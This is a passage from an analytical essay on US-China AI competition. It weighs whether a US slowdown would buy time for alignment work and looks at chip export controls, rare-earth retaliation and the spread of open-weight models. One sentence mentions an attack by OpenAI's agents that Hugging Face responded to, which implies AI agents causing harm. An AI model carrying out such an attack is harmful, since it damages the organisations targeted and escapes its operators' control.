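Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Most estimates of China's lag are between four and nine months. Suppose it is nine months and Chinese developers keep their present pace. If American developers work at half speed, the gap closes by half a month every month, and China catches up after 18 months. The Americans will have made nine months of normal progress in that time, so they have gained nine months for safety. Any other reduced speed gives the same result, because their total delay when China catches up equals their original lead.

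How much time the Americans gain depends on how the laggard responds. If Chinese developers work a quarter faster in response, they catch up after 12 months and the Americans gain only six. But Chinese laboratories also learn from American models and published research, so they might slow down when the leaders do. If their pace fell by a quarter while the American pace fell by half, they would need 36 months to catch up, and the Americans would gain 18. A lead can therefore give the leader time for safety work even if the laggard keeps competing, although probably not the full two years.

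It is harder to judge whether American companies would use the time well, because they have not yet taken it. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work. In his second essay on the subject, in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). OpenAI also says it wants to slow the pace. But both companies released stronger models that month.

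Chinese observers may not trust a slowdown either. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dismisses the proposals as an attempt by US companies to keep their market dominance and notes that they are still adding computing power and launching models. A state newspaper has its own reasons to be hostile, but the distrust still matters because Beijing would need to believe in an American slowdown before joining it.

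### The price of denying chips

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need to keep up in AI but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, are part of the answer. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, mainly in response to American tariffs. It announced much broader limits that October, ten days after the United States extended its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries. The two governments then suspended the October limits and the blacklist extension for a year.

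Retaliation therefore raised costs for American manufacturers and also helped get an American control suspended. It may have weakened the chip rules too. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that some China hawks saw the loosening of chip controls that year as an attempt to win concessions before trade talks. Retaliation can also lead to demands for more controls. Washington Examiner's *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* cites China's rare-earth restrictions when it urges Washington to keep up the pressure. In the safety model, this kind of exchange raises enmity and reduces the benefit of the lead.

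A second drawback is that China is building a chip supply that later American controls cannot cut off. Domestic chips already provide about a third of Chinese compute, by ChinaTalk's count. As that share grows, the United States will be less able to slow China by withholding chips, or to offer chips in return for joining a slowdown. The loss is still limited, because leading Chinese laboratories train mostly on Nvidia chips and Chinese factories lack the best foreign machines. It is also doubtful that selling China more chips would have preserved this influence, since Beijing wanted its own industry long before 2022 and chips keep working after the seller cuts off supply.

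Openly released models are a third risk. If American companies slow down while Chinese laboratories keep publishing their weights, anyone may be able to download a model with the same dangerous abilities some months later, and no government can recall the copies. Commey argues that the harm depends on who could have obtained similar abilities anyway. In the illustrative baseline of Commey's model, 39 percent of sophisticated attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year without open release. Publishing would therefore help defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it would help casual attackers most, because almost none of them could get a substitute on their own.

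Defenders also use such models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). Blaming the controls for most of this risk would also be unfair, since Chinese laboratories had other reasons to publish their models.

### What a weaker policy might have left

Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden administration official who works for Anthropic, asks where China would be if it had the chips as well as its present talent. The answer given in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* is "a much tighter race". Anthropic gains from restrictions on its competitors, but some of those competitors also say that the restrictions hold China back. According to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's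 cloud business, said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in AI adoption in the short term. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

In the earlier example, where capability depends only on compute, a laggard is a year behind with a fifth of the leader's compute and about five months behind with half. If China would have had half without the controls, the controls have added nearly seven months to the lead. The real figure may be much smaller, because Chinese companies also have less money and because better methods can replace some compute. But K3 came within weeks of the leaders on one index despite the controls, so even a delay of two or three months could have been the difference between a lead and none.

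Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the controls can hold China back for long, citing smuggling, efficient software and Washington's frequent changes of policy. These are good reasons to expect a smaller and shorter lead, but they don't show that the controls gained no time. The paper recommends that the United States and its allies also control access to powerful models and cloud computing. It describes the purpose of the time gained as advancing American AI capabilities, which is how American companies have mostly used it. That time would make the race safer only if those companies or the US government used it to proceed more cautiously.
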